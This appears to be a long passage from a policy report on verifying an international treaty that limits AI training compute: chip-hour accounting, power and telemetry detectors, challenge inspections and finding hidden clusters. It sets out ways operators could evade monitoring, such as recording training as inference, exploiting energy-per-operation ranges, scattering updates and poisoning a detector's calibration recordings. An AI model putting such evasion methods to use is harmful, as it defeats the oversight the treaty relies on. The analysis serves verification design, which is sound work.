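A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Its accounts might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One approved training run of 5×10²³ FLOP | 140,000 | 2% |
| Inference for customers | 5,400,000 | 75% |
| Idle | 1,300,000 | 18% |
| Unexplained | 360,000 | 5% |

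Assuming, as before, 8-bit training at half of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the month's total, so the unexplained 5% is enough for one forbidden run. An unexplained 1% would be enough only after four months, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours over time. An unexplained 0.4% of one month would be enough to reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training older models.

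Accounting is much easier under the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, because this site would take more than three years to reach it.

A careful cheat would record the time as inference or idle time rather than leave it unexplained. Reruns can expose false inference records. If the operator had recorded one forbidden run as inference, about 5.2% of the declared inference hours would be false. As with missing chips, inspectors could check a random sample, and rerunning 57 chip-hours would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, they would need about 575 chip-hours. Both are tiny amounts of computing for a site this size. Inspectors would also need to time the reruns, since an operator could declare two hours for a job that takes one and use the other hour for training.

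Deciding where to do the reruns is the harder problem. Reruns need the operator's models and customers' prompts, so both governments would have to trust that the computers wouldn't leak this data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### How much a power meter can rule out

Busy chips use more electricity than idle ones, so a meter that the operator cannot touch could help check reports of what a cluster is used for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter would miss. It can miss work because operations do not all use the same amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100, energy use ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mostly because of the number format. Even among 16-bit operations,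 the highest energy use was twice the lowest, mainly because of the particular numbers being multiplied.

An operator can exploit this by running the declared work as cheaply as possible. The inspectors must allow for the possibility that it was expensive, and the operator can spend the difference on hidden training:

hidden operations = (declared operations × range in energy per operation + uncertainty about idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

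The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combined the two limits and found that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared 16-bit format, while the hidden work can use faster 8-bit numbers. The 116% is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. If the inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, and the operator accepted the strictest restrictions considered, the figure fell to 5.9%.

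If these percentages held for the site with 10,000 H100s, they would equal about 30, 10 and 1.5 forbidden runs a month. Total energy is therefore a poor check by itself under the Scher draft. With reruns it comes close to being useful, but it still could not rule out one violation a month.

### From logs on chips to several layers of checks

The main technical proposals grew out of Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's design, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would later check that the record explained the snapshots. This requires firmware that the chip's owner can't alter, and Kimpson and colleagues note that monitoring firmware with this protection does not yet exist.

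In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks so that no single one had to be perfect. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so an operator who faked the chips' records would still have to deceive the monitoring devices and keep staff from reporting it. Many of the devices had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

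*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report from the same year by Harack and colleagues, also combines several methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the report includes inspectors, cameras, sensors on and off the chips, approval before training, cryptographic proofs and limits on the links between chips, but not reruns. Leaving out reruns would avoid the need for a trusted place to repeat the work. But a proof that a declared job took place does not rule out undeclared jobs, so the declaration could be correct but incomplete.

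Two other options involve changes to the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips and allowing only slow links between groups. The slow links could easily carry text but not the updates exchanged in ordinary large-scale training. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. The second option is to add tamper-proof processors that supervise existing chips. The same report estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind in less than two years, not counting installation.

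*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on network monitoring outside the chips, with the aim of letting an operator prove that no undeclared workload ran on a cluster. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared workloads were allowed.

### The 2026 prototypes

Training has a physical pattern that inspectors may be able to recognise. Each training step runs the model forward, as inference does, then works backward to calculate how to change the parameters, and then updates them. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use briefly dips.

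Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. The classifier needs no access to the model or its data. But the operator controls the software that reports the measurements, so it could forge them unless new hardware prevented it.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. The operator can't falsify the probe's readings through software, but inspectors would need physical access and would probably have to keep someone at the site.

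*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe, but its detector learned only from the declared work, without examples of AI training, and raised an alarm at anything else. This makes the detector harder to fool with a new disguise, but an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. In a large training run, chips alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that their detector can follow.

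| Prototype | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 chip and a small model | All training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
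| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

In the first two studies, the hardest disguise to detect was training only a small set of added parameters and scattering the updates among ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to look for the dip in power at each update. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Kimpson did not test scattered updates, so the 99.9% figure is not directly comparable.

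Kimpson also found a way to make the detector miss hidden training. Inspectors set its alarm level using recordings of permitted work. When 18 five-second recordings of training were added to 340 legitimate ones, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so nothing looked wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure no training took place while they were recording.

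On one chip, Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips and one detector per chip would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might still find a real violation by looking for persistent alarms on the same chips, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 30 days would keep about 390 chips busy. A meter for the whole site would have more trouble, because 390 chips are about 4% of the site and the simulation tested training that made up at least 20% of the AI workload. Meters on individual racks would be more suitable.

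AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would help a great deal, since inspectors could work beside employees, question them and look at the hardware. This is the most practical option for the near future, and the argument is persuasive for a project that occupies most of a data center and many of its staff. Inspectors would find it harder to notice a small run hidden among customers' jobs.

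### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. A model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computation.

The Scher draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but doesn't specify whether the computation a model uses to generate its attempts counts towards the limit. If only the updates to the model counted, and they took a tenth of the total computation, a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP and report only 10²⁴. The draft's broad definition of a training run suggests that all the computation should count, but negotiators should make this explicit.

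Reinforcement learning is also harder to detect, because the model's attempts could pass as work for customers. Inspectors who reran them would get the declared text but not learn what it was for. The operator could also send the text to a small undeclared cluster and do the updates there. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is the scattered updates, for which the results were mixed.

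However, training must eventually change the model's parameters, and inference does not change them. Inspectors could therefore check whether a site is still running the model it declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a secure processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared workload. Network monitoring could also detect a new version of the model arriving from elsewhere. These checks would be more reliable than a power signal if the hardware for them existed.

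They would not help against AI agents that do research. A team of agents could design a better training method using only inference on an approved, unchanged model, and someone could then use the method to train a more capable model within the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

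Scher and colleagues concede that checking for dangerous inference is much harder than checking for new training. They relied on the judgement that AI systems in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up progress towards superintelligence, but that judgement is no longer a safe basis for a treaty. They also warn that controls on inference would be more invasive, and that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited.

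*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes screening all inference, including users' prompts, the model's answers and its tool use, for forbidden research. Many companies already screen for other forbidden uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that no inference escaped the screening would be much harder. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all relevant clusters. Even then, a classifier would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming and permitted science. Screening could make large-scale automated research riskier to attempt, but it is unlikely to be as dependable as a count of training FLOP.

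### What companies would have to reveal

The most informative checks also require the most sensitive information. A developer's code and data may be its main advantage over competitors, and the Scher draft would give inspectors from a rival country access to both. A ban on removing files would not stop inspectors from remembering a useful technique. Screening inference would also expose customers' conversations to automated monitoring.

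Sensors outside the chip can still pose a security risk, though they seem less intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models, so a probe fast enough to recognise training may also be useful for spying. Kimpson and colleagues' meter needs only two readings a second, so it should reveal less, but it would also miss smaller runs.

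One compromise would be to keep the raw measurements at the site and let inspectors take away only the result of an agreed test. Both governments would then have to trust the computer that ran the test, which is also the difficulty with reruns.

The training limit largely determines how much companies must reveal. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, even an operator with 100,000 H100s would need more than six years to complete a forbidden run hidden in 5% of the site's capacity, so inspectors could accept fairly rough accounts of how the cluster is used and leave most code and prompts alone. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run using the same 5% could reach the limit in less than three days. Governments that choose the lower limit for safety would therefore have to persuade their companies to accept much closer scrutiny.

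## Inspection rights at declared and suspected sites

Most checks on how chips are used require inspectors on site to count the hardware, install cameras and probes, and make sure nobody has tampered with them. A treaty can give inspectors two separate rights of entry. Routine inspections are regular or continuous checks of whether a declared site matches its declaration. Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to a site where another state suspects a breach, even if the site is undeclared. They test whether the register is complete, but each visit covers only one site, so finding nothing there does not rule out undeclared clusters elsewhere.

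### What inspectors could do at declared sites

The continuous checks that Scher and colleagues want at declared clusters could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and a remote switch for disabling chips if the council could not verify compliance. Private businesses already operate under similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspectors are present. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

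Stationing two inspectors at each of the 100 to 1,000 large data centers that Baker counted in 2023 would require a staff of 200 to 2,000, before allowing for night shifts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a lighter system of occasional visits and random checks. This system would need cameras and perimeter controls only if an operator might move chips out and use them elsewhere between visits. Governments could start it immediately because it needs no new technology, but they would have to admit foreign inspectors.

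*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check inside a data center. The last column of the table shows what each check would depend on.

| Check | What it could show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | The chips match the register | Access to every room with chips |
| Chip models and total speed | The site is no larger than allowed and uses approved chips | Access to every room with chips |
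| Signs of tampering | Nobody has altered the chips | Opening the equipment |
| Activity logs | The chips ran only licensed code, for declared purposes | Logs that the owner cannot change |
| Training records | Which large training runs took place | Honest records, or logs to compare them with |

Inspectors could do the first three checks with today's chips. The last two matter most for enforcing a training limit, but they are the weakest because an operator could doctor the logs. Wasil and colleagues think inspections would probably need chips with built-in activity logs to detect unauthorised training. They would also send inspectors to developers' offices to interview staff and review code.

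The Scher draft's ban on taking data or storage devices from a training site protects trade secrets, but it also prevents anyone from re-examining the evidence later in a laboratory the inspectors trust. If an American inspector saw a suspicious log and the Chinese operator denied it, the council would have only two conflicting accounts. Both sides could avoid this by sealing a copy of the disputed records and leaving it at the site.

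### The draft's terms for a suspected site

Any party may request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The CTB's own analysts can also bring a case to the council. The council may then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. An inspection requires the council's consensus, which at first means that both the United States and China must agree.

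Once the council called for an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from other parties could watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it. The requesting state and the inspected state would both have to approve the inspectors, and the CTB would keep lists of approved people to speed this up. No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

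The requirement for credible information protects companies from speculative searches, though the draft doesn't define it. The 24-hour deadline limits the time for hiding evidence. It is short enough to prevent someone from emptying a hall of 100,000 chips, but someone could remove three servers, enough to make a covered cluster, in a van before inspectors arrived. Joint approval of the inspection team keeps out suspected spies, and the annual limit prevents harassment.

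The limit of 20 is slightly above New START's 18 inspections a year, but New START's inspectors visited known bases. If a state hid one cluster in one of 200 equally suspicious buildings, 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it in the first year, even if the owner never moved it. Scher and colleagues also suggest that a search for secret data centers might involve visiting every aluminium smelter, since smelters use comparable amounts of power. If those visits counted as challenge inspections, a country's quota could be used up by visits to 20 smelters. Challenge inspections are therefore useful for following up good intelligence, but random searches would have little chance of finding a hidden cluster.

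### When the suspect has a vote

The consensus rule lets each of the two powers block inspections at home and in friendly states. If China suspected a site in Japan, the United States could refuse on Japan's behalf, while Japan would have no vote. States with no powerful friend on the council would be the easiest to inspect, although they are unlikely to own the clusters that worry the two powers most.

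The draft seems to offer inspectors another means of access. While states are moving their chips into declared facilities, they must give inspectors timely access to relevant buildings, transport hubs and records, and the draft does not explicitly require a council vote for this. But the CTB coordinates this work, so a determined government could probably use its veto over the CTB to block this access too.

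A veto lets a government refuse inspections that a rival could use to learn about military work, disrupt a company or embarrass the government before an election. The government therefore does not have to trust the rival's motives, and both sides might refuse to sign a treaty without this protection. The veto is also arguably less harmful than it looks, because refusing an inspection would itself arouse suspicion.

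How much suspicion depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an American site is breaking the rules, and that a guilty government would always refuse an inspection. By Bayes' rule,

chance of guilt after a refusal = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × share of innocent requests refused)

If the United States refuses half of the requests concerning innocent sites, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 18%. If it refuses one in twenty, a refusal raises it to 69%. A veto is therefore tolerable if both governments rarely use it, but the draft gives them no incentive to limit its use, because a government that refuses doesn't have to give a reason, offer other evidence or accept any penalty.

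### The chemical-weapons rule

Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban in force since 1997, but reversed its voting rule. Article IX of the convention lets any party demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

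The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the timetable and the rules for the visit.

| | Scher draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Every council member must agree | Three-quarters of the council must object to stop it |
| Deadline for the vote | None | 12 hours |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
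| Team | Approved by both sides | No nationals of either side |
| People leaving the site | Officials may search them | Inspectors may not search them |
| Limit per state | 20 a year | None |

The convention makes it much harder to block an inspection but gives the host more time and more control once the inspectors arrive. The two sides may negotiate the site's boundary for up to three days. Inspectors may search commercial vehicles leaving the site, with some restrictions, but not people or their private cars, which would be a serious gap in a treaty covering chips. The host may also cover computers and log them off. This hides little that inspectors need at a chemical plant, but at a suspected cluster they might see rows of covered cabinets without learning whether these held AI chips. The host must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, but an AI treaty would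 do better to let inspectors open a cabinet and read the labels while the screens stay off.

To discourage abuse, the council reviews each inspection afterwards and can consider making a state that misused the right pay part of the cost. The draft has no such penalty, perhaps because the veto makes one unnecessary.

Copying the convention's rule into a council of two would give each power an unconditional right to enter the other's buildings, up to the annual limit. If China asked to inspect an American site, neither country could vote, so nobody could object. The September draft avoids this by letting a majority of a larger council decide.

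### A right that nobody has used

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. The council has therefore never had occasion to block one.

Governments have had suspicions but have responded to them in other ways. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere under separate arrangements. Governments also use the convention's milder procedure, in which the council forwards a question and the other state has 10 days to answer. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France and at least one other state made such a request in March 2026. In April 2018, after a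 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites rather than request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have used its right to an inspection.

The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. It is clearer that a strong right to inspect does not by itself lead to inspections. A government that demands one makes a public accusation, may reveal how it got its information, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. New START inspections required no accusation, and both sides used nearly all of the inspections they were allowed. A chip treaty could copy this by letting each power choose a few undeclared buildings to inspect each year without giving a reason. Governments would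 then get used to such visits, and requesting one would no longer cause a diplomatic crisis.

Practical preparations also lapse when nobody tests them. By May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 parties had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had not given usable information about visas. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. Under a treaty that promises access in 24 hours, a visa delay could in effect block an inspection.

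### Would the two powers give up the veto?

The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so each has accepted in principle that foreign inspectors may visit any site on its territory without its consent. This is the best evidence that a stronger rule is possible. But the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Data centers also hold more secrets than most chemical plants, and requests to inspect them would come mainly from one powerful rival.

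Neither government has publicly said which rule it would accept for AI. An unconditional right to enter any building looks unlikely at present, and Wasil and colleagues note that governments may see even ordinary inspections as invasive. A more realistic compromise might allow each power a small number of refusals a year and require it to offer other evidence whenever it used one. Each power could then keep inspectors out of its most sensitive sites but would have reason not to use a refusal on an ordinary warehouse.

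### If China suspected a warehouse in Ohio

Suppose Chinese intelligence believes that an unlisted warehouse in Ohio holds 2,000 H100s. Under the report's usual assumptions, those chips could complete a forbidden training run in just under six days.

China could begin by asking for an explanation. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. It might reply that the building belongs to a film studio, and the draft doesn't specify how much proof it must provide. China could skip this step and request an inspection, which would give the United States less warning.

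China would then have to show its evidence to the council, and half of the council is American. Satellite images might be safe to share, but an employee's report could expose the employee. If China withheld evidence, the United States could say the information was not credible and ask for more. The council has no deadline for deciding, so the dispute could continue for weeks while the chips kept running.

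The vote that follows requires consensus, so the United States could block an inspection by voting no. The council could not punish it for refusing, because finding that a party has broken the agreement also requires consensus.

If the United States agreed, the 24 hours would start. But American officials would have known about the request since China made it, so the operator might have had much longer to prepare. Chinese officials could watch the exits only if they already had people nearby, perhaps at a declared data center. The owner might ask a court to keep the inspectors out. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches, while the Scher draft leaves the question open. The United States could also reject inspectors one by one if the list of approved inspectors was not ready.

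Once inside, the inspectors should easily recognise a cluster of this size. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or more and less reliable for those of 16. If the servers were gone, heavy power cables and cooling equipment would suggest that a cluster had been there but would not prove it. If the inspectors found 2,000 chips, the breach would be obvious, but the United States could still prevent the council from declaring a breach.

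China would then have to act alone. It could impose sanctions, give a year's notice that it was leaving, or claim that it had enough evidence to justify the cyberattacks or military strikes that the draft permits as a last resort. The veto removes the most peaceful way to settle the question, which is to inspect the warehouse. The United States would face the same choices if it suspected a Chinese site and Beijing vetoed an inspection.

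Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States could not have stopped the inspection by voting against it. However, inspectors might not have got inside until about five days after it received notice. By then, the 2,000 chips could have completed most of a forbidden training run. An AI treaty would need both the convention's voting rule and the draft's 24-hour deadline.

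## Finding clusters that were not declared

Completeness is the hardest thing to check about a register, because inspectors don't know where to look for a cluster that a state left out. If the United States left out a cluster in an Ohio warehouse, for example, China could ask to inspect the building only if it already suspected it.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a treaty would fail first at finding undeclared clusters. They divide enforcement into watching the chips at declared sites, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The first two cost more as the training limit falls, but they remain possible because inspectors can cut the power to known chips and governments can halt the production of new ones. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, and a lower training limit means that smaller sites matter.

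If governments tracked new chips successfully, they would have to find chips already hidden only once, when the treaty began, because no more could reach secret sites afterwards. Most proposals concentrate on declared sites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no method of detecting hidden sites.

### Detection by size of site

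Analysts can recognise a large data center in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but often needs cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out. This clue disappears for smaller data centers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

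| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 other data centers worldwide, and some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on a roof or pad | Thousands of data centers, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

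The evidence that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from one classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to show where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The result for large sites also depends on nobody trying to hide them. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The Ohio warehouse, with 2,000 H100s, would use about 2 MW, so satellites would probably miss it even if nobody tried to hide it.

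More efficient chips will make a 10 MW detection limit less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that computing speed per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. After three years of such growth, a 10 MW site could match the computing speed of about 40,000 H100s.

Electricity records can also help to find undeclared clusters, because data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. Electricity companies would also have to share their records, and a government hiding a cluster could stop them from doing so. The records are most useful for checking a building identified in satellite images, or for finding one that looks ordinary but uses more power than expected.

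Other national technical means have narrower uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Intercepting communications may reveal little, since the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the site. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site but are impractical for searching a whole country. A determined government could weaken most of these signals.

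### How much computing capacity has a known address

Public researchers have located far more chips than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% suggests. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Koopmanschap and Barten applied it to a later total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* reports that the database covered 26% of that total, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents, by the end of March 2026, so the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, not individual chips. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44%, across 86 sites.

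This progress is weak evidence of how well anyone could find a hidden site. Epoch AI learns of data centers from company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images, and most owners had no reason to keep their sites secret. The sites are also very large. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment, an average of about 160 megawatts each.

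Public evidence can reveal large sites in China too. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had a computing capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Chip accounting

Governments could also look for missing chips in the records instead of searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips because a state that already had them could probably hide clusters of 5,000. More than 80% of the power that data centers used in 2024 also went to computing other than AI, so inspectors searching for data centers would spend most of their time at the wrong ones. The accounts would work like this:

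unexplained chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips certified as destroyed − chips unsold or in transit

Nobody can fill in this formula yet because no state has declared its clusters, but the Epoch AI ownership estimates mentioned earlier allow a rough first calculation.

| Group | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
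| Attributed to Chinese owners as a group | 1.12 million |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |
| Still unexplained after more research | Perhaps 1 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten use the last figure, which is their own guess, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit holds only if chips with known owners are never at secret sites. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but its *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not location. A government could build a secret cluster with the help of a well-known company, and no chips would appear to be missing. Under a treaty, a chip should count as accounted for only after inspectors have found it at a declared site.

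The accounts would also have to be very accurate. A thousand H100s, enough to break the Scher draft's limit in 12 days, are 0.005% of 20.2 million. Public estimates are much rougher because they rely on company revenue, average prices and analysts' reports. CoreWeave, a cloud company, publishes unusually detailed figures, yet Epoch AI's 90% range for CoreWeave's holdings at the end of 2025 runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 55,000 H100-equivalents, the width of that range, could perform a forbidden run in about five hours.

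Treaty officials would have better data, including manufacturers' sales records and, in many cases, serial numbers. They would still need to allow for chips between the factory and the data center. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and chips can take weeks or months to go into use after delivery. A state could claim that missing chips were in a warehouse, but inspectors could ask to see them.

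Chip accounting can already reveal gaps at a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 are unexplained, though nobody has proved that they went to China. Under a treaty, a gap like this would justify asking the company for records and, if the records did not convincingly explain it, requesting an inspection.

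Comparing countries' trade records can reveal signs of smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs data also help estimate each country's total AI computing capacity, which its national register has to match. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

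### Smuggled chips

The United States has banned the export of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have sent them there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined them. It first added up the chips that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed and a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro account for nearly nine-tenths of these. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, assuming that reporters and officials had detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling. For the second estimate, it multiplied the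 number of sellers in China by how much each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. That agreement is reassuring, but some of the same reports were used in both methods, and the detection rate is largely a guess based on detection rates for crimes such as tax evasion.

Other estimates are similarly uncertain. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled into China at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

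Many of the chips smuggled into China are probably in ordinary commercial data centers rather than secret government clusters. Selling them is legal inside China, so the Chinese government may be able to find and declare much of this stock. Buyers would be more willing to come forward if the treaty protected them from American penalties, and the United States would learn more from an honest declaration than from punishing past purchases. If China declared far fewer chips than even the low estimate of smuggling implied, American officials would have good reason to ask where the rest had gone.

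### Keeping new chips out of hidden sites

Sales of AI chips are growing fast, so the number governments must trace depends on when they start. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, a tenth of the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten used.

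*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories that governments would need to watch. Inspectors could count both the finished processors and the special memory attached to them, then compare the totals. AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips made in the same factories because they have much more of this memory and large circuits for multiplying matrices.

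The Scher draft would halt AI chip production at any factory where monitoring was not in place. Its council could also cap the world's annual output to prevent any state from building up a large stock and then leaving the agreement. Parties would need the council's consent to sell chip-making equipment, even to each other, since a country could join, build a chip industry and withdraw. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests banning new AI chips if monitoring fails altogether, though this would also rule out their peaceful uses.

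Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex. Simpler factories might eventually be enough if training needed less computation, but they would still be easier to find than the small clusters they supplied. Thieves could also steal chips in transit, and a low training limit would make even small thefts matter. Monitoring production is therefore the most dependable way to stop the stock of hidden chips from growing, but it cannot reveal those already hidden.

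### Police, foreign inspectors and insiders

Scher and colleagues propose combining many methods and rate how useful each would be to a country's own authorities and to other states checking on it. The ratings are their judgements, not test results. The table gives a selection for two sizes of cluster.

| Method | 10,000 H100s: own authorities | 10,000 H100s: other states | 16 H100s: own authorities | 16 H100s: other states |
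|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Somewhat | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | Very | No | No |
| Interviews and human sources | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Sting operations | No | No | Very | No |
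| Black-market monitoring | No | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Very | Somewhat | Very |

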